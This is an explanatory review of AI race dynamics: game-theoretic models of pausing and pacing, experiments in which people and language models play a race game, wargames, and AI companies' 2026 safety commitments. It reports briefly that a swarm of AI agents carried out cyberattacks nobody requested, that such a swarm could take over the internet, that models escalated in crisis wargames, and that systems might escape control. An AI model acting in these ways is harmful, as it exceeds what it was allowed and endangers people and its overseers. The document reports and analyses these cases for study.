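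The fourth world, Subversion, requires unequal rivals. If the front-runner's lead is 0.3, twice what racing can make up, the laggard wins only 5% of the time when both pause but 18% when it races alone. When *C* is 2, the front-runner pauses because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to cause a disaster, while the laggard races because it has little to lose. The chance of disaster is under 3%, compared with 15% if both raced. Once *C* passes about 3.9, the laggard pauses too.

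Reducing the winner's advantage makes restraint easier. For equal rivals, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.59 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. A leading state could try to lower *W* by promising not to use its lead to threaten others' survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that such promises are hard to believe, since breaking them could bring enormous gains and a government's intentions may change. Doubling σ to 0.2 has a larger effect, lowering the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to secure victory.

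These results depend on how much danger a state accepts for speed. If racing gave the same boost with a 5% chance of disaster instead of 15%, a lone racer would stop only when *C* reached about 6.8.

### Keeping pace with safety research

The states in that model choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment and can see each other's progress. A firm's speed ranges from 0, a pause, to 1, a full race, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than a full race. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, even if the other firm has been cautious. This risk may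 grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

Each firm's profits rise by α for every unit of its own capability and fall by a smaller amount, β, for every unit of its rival's, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other advance to the threshold and then move with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that has fallen behind races to draw level, and the leader chooses whether and when to wait. A leader that waits gives up its lead, but the two can then pace together without danger.

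Which profile is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk. Pacing is an equilibrium only if the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Suppose one unit of capability is a year's progress at full speed, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. A firm's profits then rise by about 65% with each year of its own progress and fall by about 26% with each year of its rival's. Let safety advance at half of full speed, so *g* is 0.5. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10 a year. This extra growth is worth the danger if the effective hazard is below 0.10, which is equivalent to a chance of disaster of just under 10% a year.

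The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25 here. It is higher because a firm that slows down when its rival always races gives up its own growth without slowing the rival's.

| Effective hazard per year | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing, but not permanent pacing from the threshold |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not the racing profile |

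In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace. With a constant hazard of 0.15 above the threshold and a discount rate of 0.25, pacing is worth 6.7 times a firm's current annual profit, and racing 5 times. But neither firm can get the higher value by slowing down alone. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too, and this small loss is enough to keep both racing.

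Meeting the lower cutoff therefore guarantees only that pacing is possible for two firms that start level at the safety threshold. They may still race, because racing may be an equilibrium too. Meeting the cutoff also helps little if capabilities are already far above the threshold, because the wait for safety to catch up would be long and dangerous, and a leader in the model prefers to keep racing. The result offers limited reassurance to anyone who thinks AI is already far ahead of safety research.

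Faster safety research helps. If *g* were 0.8 in the hypothetical case, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.10, because the firms would give up less growth by pacing. But the firms in the model can't speed up safety research themselves, and they count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to everyone else.

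### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals may learn of an advance only months later. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing, and otherwise races. A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival can then race too, but it never catches up because both firms are now at full speed.

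With the hypothetical numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, joint pacing is an equilibrium if the lag is no more than about 28 months. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is only about five months. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, joint pacing is an equilibrium at any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to firms' internal systems, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag. In this version of the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. The model therefore leaves out accidents during internal use, which would give firms another reason to want each other's unreleased systems inspected.

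### Misjudged risk, more rivals and cheating

These models assume that the players know the danger and agree about it. Real governments act on their own estimates, and if those differ, the less worried government can lead both to race. If one government puts *C* at 4 and its equal rival puts it at 1, the rival will race whatever the first government does. The first government will then race too, because pausing against a racing rival makes sense only when *C* is above 8.9.

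Roussel and colleagues accept that the choice depends on perceptions, but reply that concern is growing. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is reasonable evidence that the subject has become respectable in politics, but it doesn't show how American or Chinese leaders weigh a disaster against losing the race. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic did say in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused, which is consistent with a trust dilemma.

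Leaders may also value victory more than the models suppose. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a 10% chance of doom is enough to create a trust dilemma if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. One commenter objected that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author replied that most decision-makers in government don't think about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might.

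The models of restraint also have only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this on the grounds that few states have the computing power and talent to compete, but they expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be sure that all of them are holding back. If it has four rivals and there is an independent 90% chance that each is holding back, it can be only 66% sure that all four are.

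Fudenberg and Koh (2026) offer a partial answer in *Racing to Ruin*, a companion model in which firms stop for good and one firm's stop may lead the others to stop too. If every firm sees each stop immediately and knows that the others are rational, the technology never passes a fixed limit in any equilibrium, for any number of firms. Both conditions matter. In a two-firm version, news of a stop is delayed and each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is middling, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster monitoring can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

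Inspectors verifying that a state has no forbidden AI project may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centres, which states could keep separate from military computing. They concede that distributed training or more efficient algorithms would weaken this argument. Commercial use weakens it too, because companies train new models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers.

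*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pay for monitoring and face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1 from an open race. A country that cheats ends up in the open race if its rival finds out in time. A 32% chance of being found out in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from restraint. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

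Computing power keeps growing during a pause, however, so a secret project gets faster. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it started when the agreement did, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. Inspectors have less time to find the project as the pause goes on, so monitoring has to become more intensive. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to at least 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and prices for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts for a real treaty. The time to respond shrinks regardless of those choices, because computing power keeps growing.

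## Experiments and role-playing games

In the models described so far, players work out their payoffs and act on them. Researchers have tested how real people behave by paying volunteers to play a simplified AI race, and by asking players to act as governments and companies in longer games.

### A race with a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and told each that they represented a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 to Safe's 1 against a Safe rival and 2 to Safe's 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Participants could see both companies' past choices, progress, earnings and risk.

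The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there was a 20% chance that it would end, which gives nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies tied for the lead split the points.

The winner then faced a setback with a probability equal to the maximum risk for that race (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner who suffered a setback lost the prize and everything else earned in the race. Tied companies each faced their own risk, and a loser faced none.

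Take a hypothetical race that ends after five rounds, with a maximum risk of 60%.

| A's choices | B's choices | A's risk of a setback | A's expected points | B's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 0% | 55 | 55 |
| Unsafe in round 1 only | Always Safe | 12% | 93.6 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe in round 1 only | Unsafe in round 2 only | 12% | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 60% | 44.8 | 3 |
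| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 60% | 24 | 24 |

In the second row, A earns 2.4 points in the first round, a total of 4 in the other rounds and 100 for winning, and keeps the resulting 106.4 points with a probability of 88%. A single Unsafe move is very tempting because a half-step lead wins the whole prize. But if B answers with its own Unsafe move, they tie, and each does worse than if neither had taken the risk. Racing in every round is worth less to A than mutual restraint, even if B never responds.

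If players make the same choice throughout, the risk level determines what kind of game they are in. In a race of average length, two Safe players expect 59 points each. At 10% risk, two Unsafe players expect 61.2 each, so both do better by racing and there is no dilemma. Two Unsafe players expect only 27.2 each at 60% risk and 6.8 each at 90%, and the game at both of these levels is a trust dilemma. A player should choose Safe at 60% risk if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will too, and at 90% risk if it is at least 3% sure.

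### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at the 10% level, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

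The researchers added the 10% risk level later. People chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often at that level than at the higher ones, a small-to-moderate difference. But the three groups took part at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels are not statistically significant.

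These results conflict with the models of restraint in the previous section. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cuts the confidence a player needs from 68% to 3%, but people raced as much as before. One reason may be that the calculation covers only players who never change course. At the 90% level, someone who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds runs a 10% risk of a setback and beats a rival who is always Safe. Many participants may also have been guessing, since a rate of 56% is close to the 50% expected from chance.

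### Rivals, leads and first moves

The data didn't support their predictions, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to what their rival had just done. For example, a player who has just chosen Safe might have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next if the rival also chose Safe. If the rival chose Unsafe, that chance would rise to about 65%. When each side matches the other's risks in this way, a trust dilemma turns into a race.

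Even this result depends on the method. The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others overall. There, an Unsafe last move by the rival raises the chance of Unsafe play only from 50% to 57%, and the effect is just short of statistically significant. Some of what looks like retaliation may be pairs settling into a shared habit.

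The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step behind raised a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 57%. This effect is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the same regression implies that players who were ahead took slightly more risk than players who were behind. A real effect of falling behind could still be hidden, because players who like to race tend to end up in front.

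People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it in later rounds, by about seven percentage points from a baseline of 50%, or five after controlling for the recent history of the race. Together, these factors explain little of why a person chose Safe in one round and Unsafe in the next.

Fernández Domingos and Han summarised the behaviour with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change. The other two copy the rival's last move and differ only in their opening move. In the researchers' evolutionary model, players gradually adopt whichever strategy earns more and sometimes switch at random. With standard settings, the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at the two lower risk levels and almost none at 90%. To get close to what people did, the researchers had to make earnings matter much less and random switching more common.

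In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later sorted 341 participants into groups. Half opened aggressively and then reciprocated, 39% started cautiously, and the rest were split evenly between those who raced to catch up and those who stuck with what they were doing. These shares are rough because the groups overlap a good deal.

The experiment can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival and none developed the same technology alone. It also leaves out the shared danger of an AI race, since a setback harms only the company that suffers it. At the 90% level, someone facing a rival who is always Unsafe can do better by finishing half a step behind, where there is no risk. The experiment does offer some evidence that people match a rival's risks even when the prize is £2 and the rival is a stranger. An executive with billions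 at stake might calculate more carefully or feel more pressure.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play this game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. People chose it 56% of the time, and Google's three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

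The models also reacted differently to danger. This table gives the share of Unsafe choices over whole races for the five models with published figures at each level, and the evolutionary model's prediction.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
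| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |

Each model's figure comes from only ten races, but the differences between models are too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to risk, choosing Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its choices followed the payoffs much more closely than people's choices did.

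GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human one, but people's choices depended mainly on the rival's last move, which had little bearing on GPT-5.4-nano's. Of the seven models, only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly followed its rival's moves as people did, and it raced far less than they did. GPT-5-nano's choices depended mainly on its position in the race.

Individual people also varied much more than repeated runs of one model. 99% of GPT-5-nano players fell into the cautious-starter group. Pham and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from five rounds who was playing. It recognised 97% of the games played by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only a third of those played by people. Different people resembled different models.

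Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily, although most of the formal models predict more racing as rivals are added. These races are a poor test of that prediction because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies.

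### When a model gives the advice

These differences would matter if officials or executives asked a language model whether to match a rival's speed. Given the same facts at the 10% risk level, GPT-5-nano would usually recommend caution and Gemini 3 Flash would always recommend speed. Ten copies of one model might agree only because they are copies, whereas ten human advisers would probably disagree, and their argument might expose a weak assumption.

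The wording of a request could matter more than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive had a particular attitude to risk, on a six-step scale. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference. So an official who describes their government as bold may get a recommendation to race that depends more on that description than on the situation.

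A model can also give a fluent answer without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. It never chose Unsafe when told the game was about technology companies, but chose it up to a third of the time under other stories with identical rules. The seven newer models may understand the game far better, but their choices alone can't establish that.

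Military wargames have produced similar differences between models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated 14-day crisis in which language models chose among 27 options, ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first, none later de-escalated, and all were prone to arms-racing. In another comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much less prone to escalate than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the models behaved most aggressively in the role of the United States. Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is out of date. A government choosing an AI adviser today would have to test the model it planned to use, with the same role and wording.

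### Intelligence Rising

Participants in the online experiment could only choose a speed. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018, players can also talk, sign agreements and take other actions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early description of the game, presents it as a way to illuminate plausible futures, find critical decision points and raise awareness.

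In the structured version, four teams play two states and two multinational technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", which shows how discoveries depend on one another. It also takes up to two policy actions of its own invention. All teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's. A facilitator then works out what happens and keeps track of each team's budget and "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

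In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) collected lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. They report that races destabilised the simulated world and that cooperation between states was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness. Cybersecurity was critical, unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically, and companies' interests were hard to align with those of their governments.

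Most of the formal models leave out this last problem because they treat each country as a single player. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might be an equilibrium for the two governments and still fail if their companies have reasons to keep racing. In other respects, the games' results match the models. Players repeatedly seek mutual restraint, as they would in a trust dilemma, but then have trouble relying on it, as one would expect from the models of monitoring and hidden capabilities.

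The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the rules favor a race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the game deals with conditions resembling a race to advanced AI, so players do not have to decide whether there is one. Teams get a separate allocation for research every turn, but a treaty takes up one of only two policy actions, which must also cover everything else a government might want to do. Teams also commit in secret, so none can check another's promise to slow down until the turn is over. A game with five policy actions and research budgets visible to all teams might produce more treaties, and those treaties might last longer.

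The evidence is also indirect. It comes from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, and three of the paper's four authors helped to develop the game, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks. These people know the game very well, but they may remember a collapsed treaty better than an uneventful one that held. Their recollections are good evidence that agreements and attempts to break them are a normal part of play, but not a sound basis for estimating how often real treaties would fail.

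### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president after intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered to be AGI and asked for government support.

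Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend speeding up American progress or countering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. This fits the models in which the choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. Because everyone had the same briefing, much of the disagreement came from what they already believed about AI.

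As in Intelligence Rising, the rival's race is a premise of the exercise. No participant played China, so nobody could find out whether China would have accepted an American offer or whether it had started its programme out of fear of the United States. Participants did debate whether the technical claims behind China's timetable and the company's announcement were true, and they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first. Those who already believed in a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

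## How AI companies behave under competition

In the RAND exercise, the organisers told players that a rival was racing. Observers of real companies have to infer this from how the companies behave.

Evidence of racing has to show that a company put speed ahead of safety or another aim, and that it did so because of a rival. Outsiders can sometimes see that a company cut its testing short or brought a launch forward when a competitor was about to release a model, but they have to guess at the motive. A company might also weaken a safety promise and name its rivals as the reason. This is better evidence because the company states its motive, although it may be making an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway.

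### Shorter tests and weaker promises

OpenAI presented its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests into about a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI admitted the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests told the newspaper that competition was the cause. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations could be true, since competition gives a company a reason to automate its tests.

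AI companies' safety frameworks set out the precautions they will take with dangerous models. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception, on the grounds that the company would then be adding little to the danger.

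How much risk a second dangerous model adds depends on the type of danger. If a rival's model already gives criminals usable instructions for a weapon, a second model with the same flaw may add little risk. But every additional system is another chance for loss of control. If each of two systems has an independent 5% chance of escaping control, releasing the second raises the chance that at least one escapes from 5% to almost 10%.

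In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving so fast. Anthropic did promise to publish regular reports on risk. According to Time, it also promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

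Anthropic removed a limit on its own speed and cited its competitors as the reason, which is very close to the definition of racing. Proving that it raced would also require evidence that it later trained a model the old policy would have stopped. Anthropic's argument assumes that one company's restraint achieves very little. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals partly slow down too, which removes some of the risk, though much less than a rule that binds every lab.

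### What the spending shows

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025 and told investors in February 2026 to expect between $175 billion and $185 billion that year. Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025 and forecast between $115 billion and $135 billion for 2026. Most of the increase was for data centres and chips.

These companies are clearly in a hurry, but the totals don't show whether anyone is sacrificing safety or why. A company with more orders than it can serve would build data centres even without rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the leading companies as in "an outright race to win market share" and investors' money. He notes that Anthropic, then preparing to sell shares to the public, put its potential market at $30 trillion. A company that believes this has an enormous incentive to grow, whether or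 not it thinks anyone will get to AGI first.

It would be more useful to know what share of its computing power each company gives to safety research, and whether that share falls when a competitor pulls ahead.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see everyone else's and can then change their own. After three rounds, each risk had an average severity rating on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and an estimated chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

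One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race to develop and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Assuming governments and companies carried on as before, the experts rated its severity at 3.49, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest on the list. They put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

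The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies adopt pragmatic safety measures. In that scenario, they put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics lower, at between 5% and 10%, but the chance from dangerous capabilities and from each of four other risks stayed above 10%. However, the scenario assumes that governments and companies adopt the measures, and competition is one reason they might not.

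The study is good evidence that specialists take the danger seriously, but it can't establish that companies are racing, because the definition already describes a race that leads to unsafe releases. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The panel finished before most of the events of 2026, including the companies' calls to slow down.

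### Delayed releases

Suppose a company shelves a finished model because it deceived users in tests, while competitors go ahead with theirs. The company has acted on its safety tests despite competition, but it may not have given up much, because businesses don't want to pay for a model that deceives them. Holding back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people would be a stronger sign of restraint.

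Government restrictions caused some of the delays in 2026, so those delays should not be counted as evidence of restraint by the companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The government also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

### The calls to pace the frontier

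In several steps during 2026, AI company employees and executives called for pacing, or developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. They promised much less than the headlines suggested.

| Date in 2026 | What people did | What companies committed to |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees published an open letter on pacing | Nothing |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress | Anthropic alone would admit outside evaluators |
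| 12 September | The heads of rival companies endorsed the idea | No limit on speed |
| 29 September | Six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord | Safety controls and audits |
| November | Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that included speed limits | Anthropic took first steps towards the proposal |

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would give the world the option of slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier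 Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

The signatories disagreed about what they were supporting. The Decoder quotes comments that some of them posted with their names. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but that he signed because a plan would be better than panic in a crisis.

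Even so, the letter is some of the best public evidence on motive. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the signatories as writing that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". More than 1,300 people who know the companies from the inside signed it. But they are not neutral. An executive who would rather not slow down alone has a reason to stress the pressure from rivals, and so does a researcher who wants the government to step in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording.

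Amodei's own position changed over the summer. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones. He thought tougher rules might become necessary, but warned against getting ahead of the evidence. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons:

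- AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.
- In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

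He had rejected calls for a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argued that researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. AI companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see what a company is doing but does not require it to slow down.

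*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the order of events on 12 September. Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of these statements specified a speed, a date or a model that would be delayed. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This could relieve some pressure from investors, but OpenAI could still develop AI just as fast as a private company.

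The executives spoke amid strong political pressure. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz suggests a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The executives may well have been sincere, but they also had a good reason to make the same statements if they were not.

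In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. He proposed legislation to require risk assessments and audits and to limit how far AI could improve itself without human control. He rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract staff and customers and their rivals copy them. He acknowledges that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. As evidence that the strategy works, he says other companies became more interested in a safety practice after job candidates told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. This may be true, but it is one executive's account of his own company's influence. A fair test would compare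 how much safety work rivals copied with how much faster they moved to keep up.

### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to four layers of safety controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the Accord as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms more bluntly, ending with "police yourselves".

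The Accord removes one obstacle to safety work. A company may fall behind its rivals if it is the only one paying for audits, but if all of them pay, none is at a disadvantage. This works only if they all keep their word, and Gan notes that the Accord has no penalties.

The Accord also has no terms on speed, which is why Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow a race. A company could pass every audit and still develop its next model as fast as its chips allow. Audits might slow a company indirectly if they uncovered problems that took time to fix, but otherwise the Accord gives it no reason to slow down. The heads of four leading developers endorsed pacing in September, and their companies signed the Accord, which has no pacing terms, later that month.

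### Would pacing protect the leaders?

In a post that Berkowitz quotes, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Fudenberg and Koh name the writer Cory Doctorow among the critics who have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

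It is reasonable to suspect that commercial interest influenced the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the AI race. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning when he made it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition authorities normally object when rivals agree to limit their output, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support.

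Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on whose speed the rules limit. Suppose a newcomer is 12 months of full-speed work behind the leader. If a rule halves both companies' speed, the newcomer stays 12 months of work behind and can't overtake by working harder. If the rule applies only to the most capable models, the newcomer can continue at full speed while the leader goes at half speed, and it catches up after two years. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing companies are closer to the second case, because the follower races to catch up while the leader waits. The testing law that Amodei proposed in June would also have applied only to models above a certain amount of computing power. But such rules could still favour the leaders if audits cost every company about the same, because a newcomer has less revenue to pay for them.

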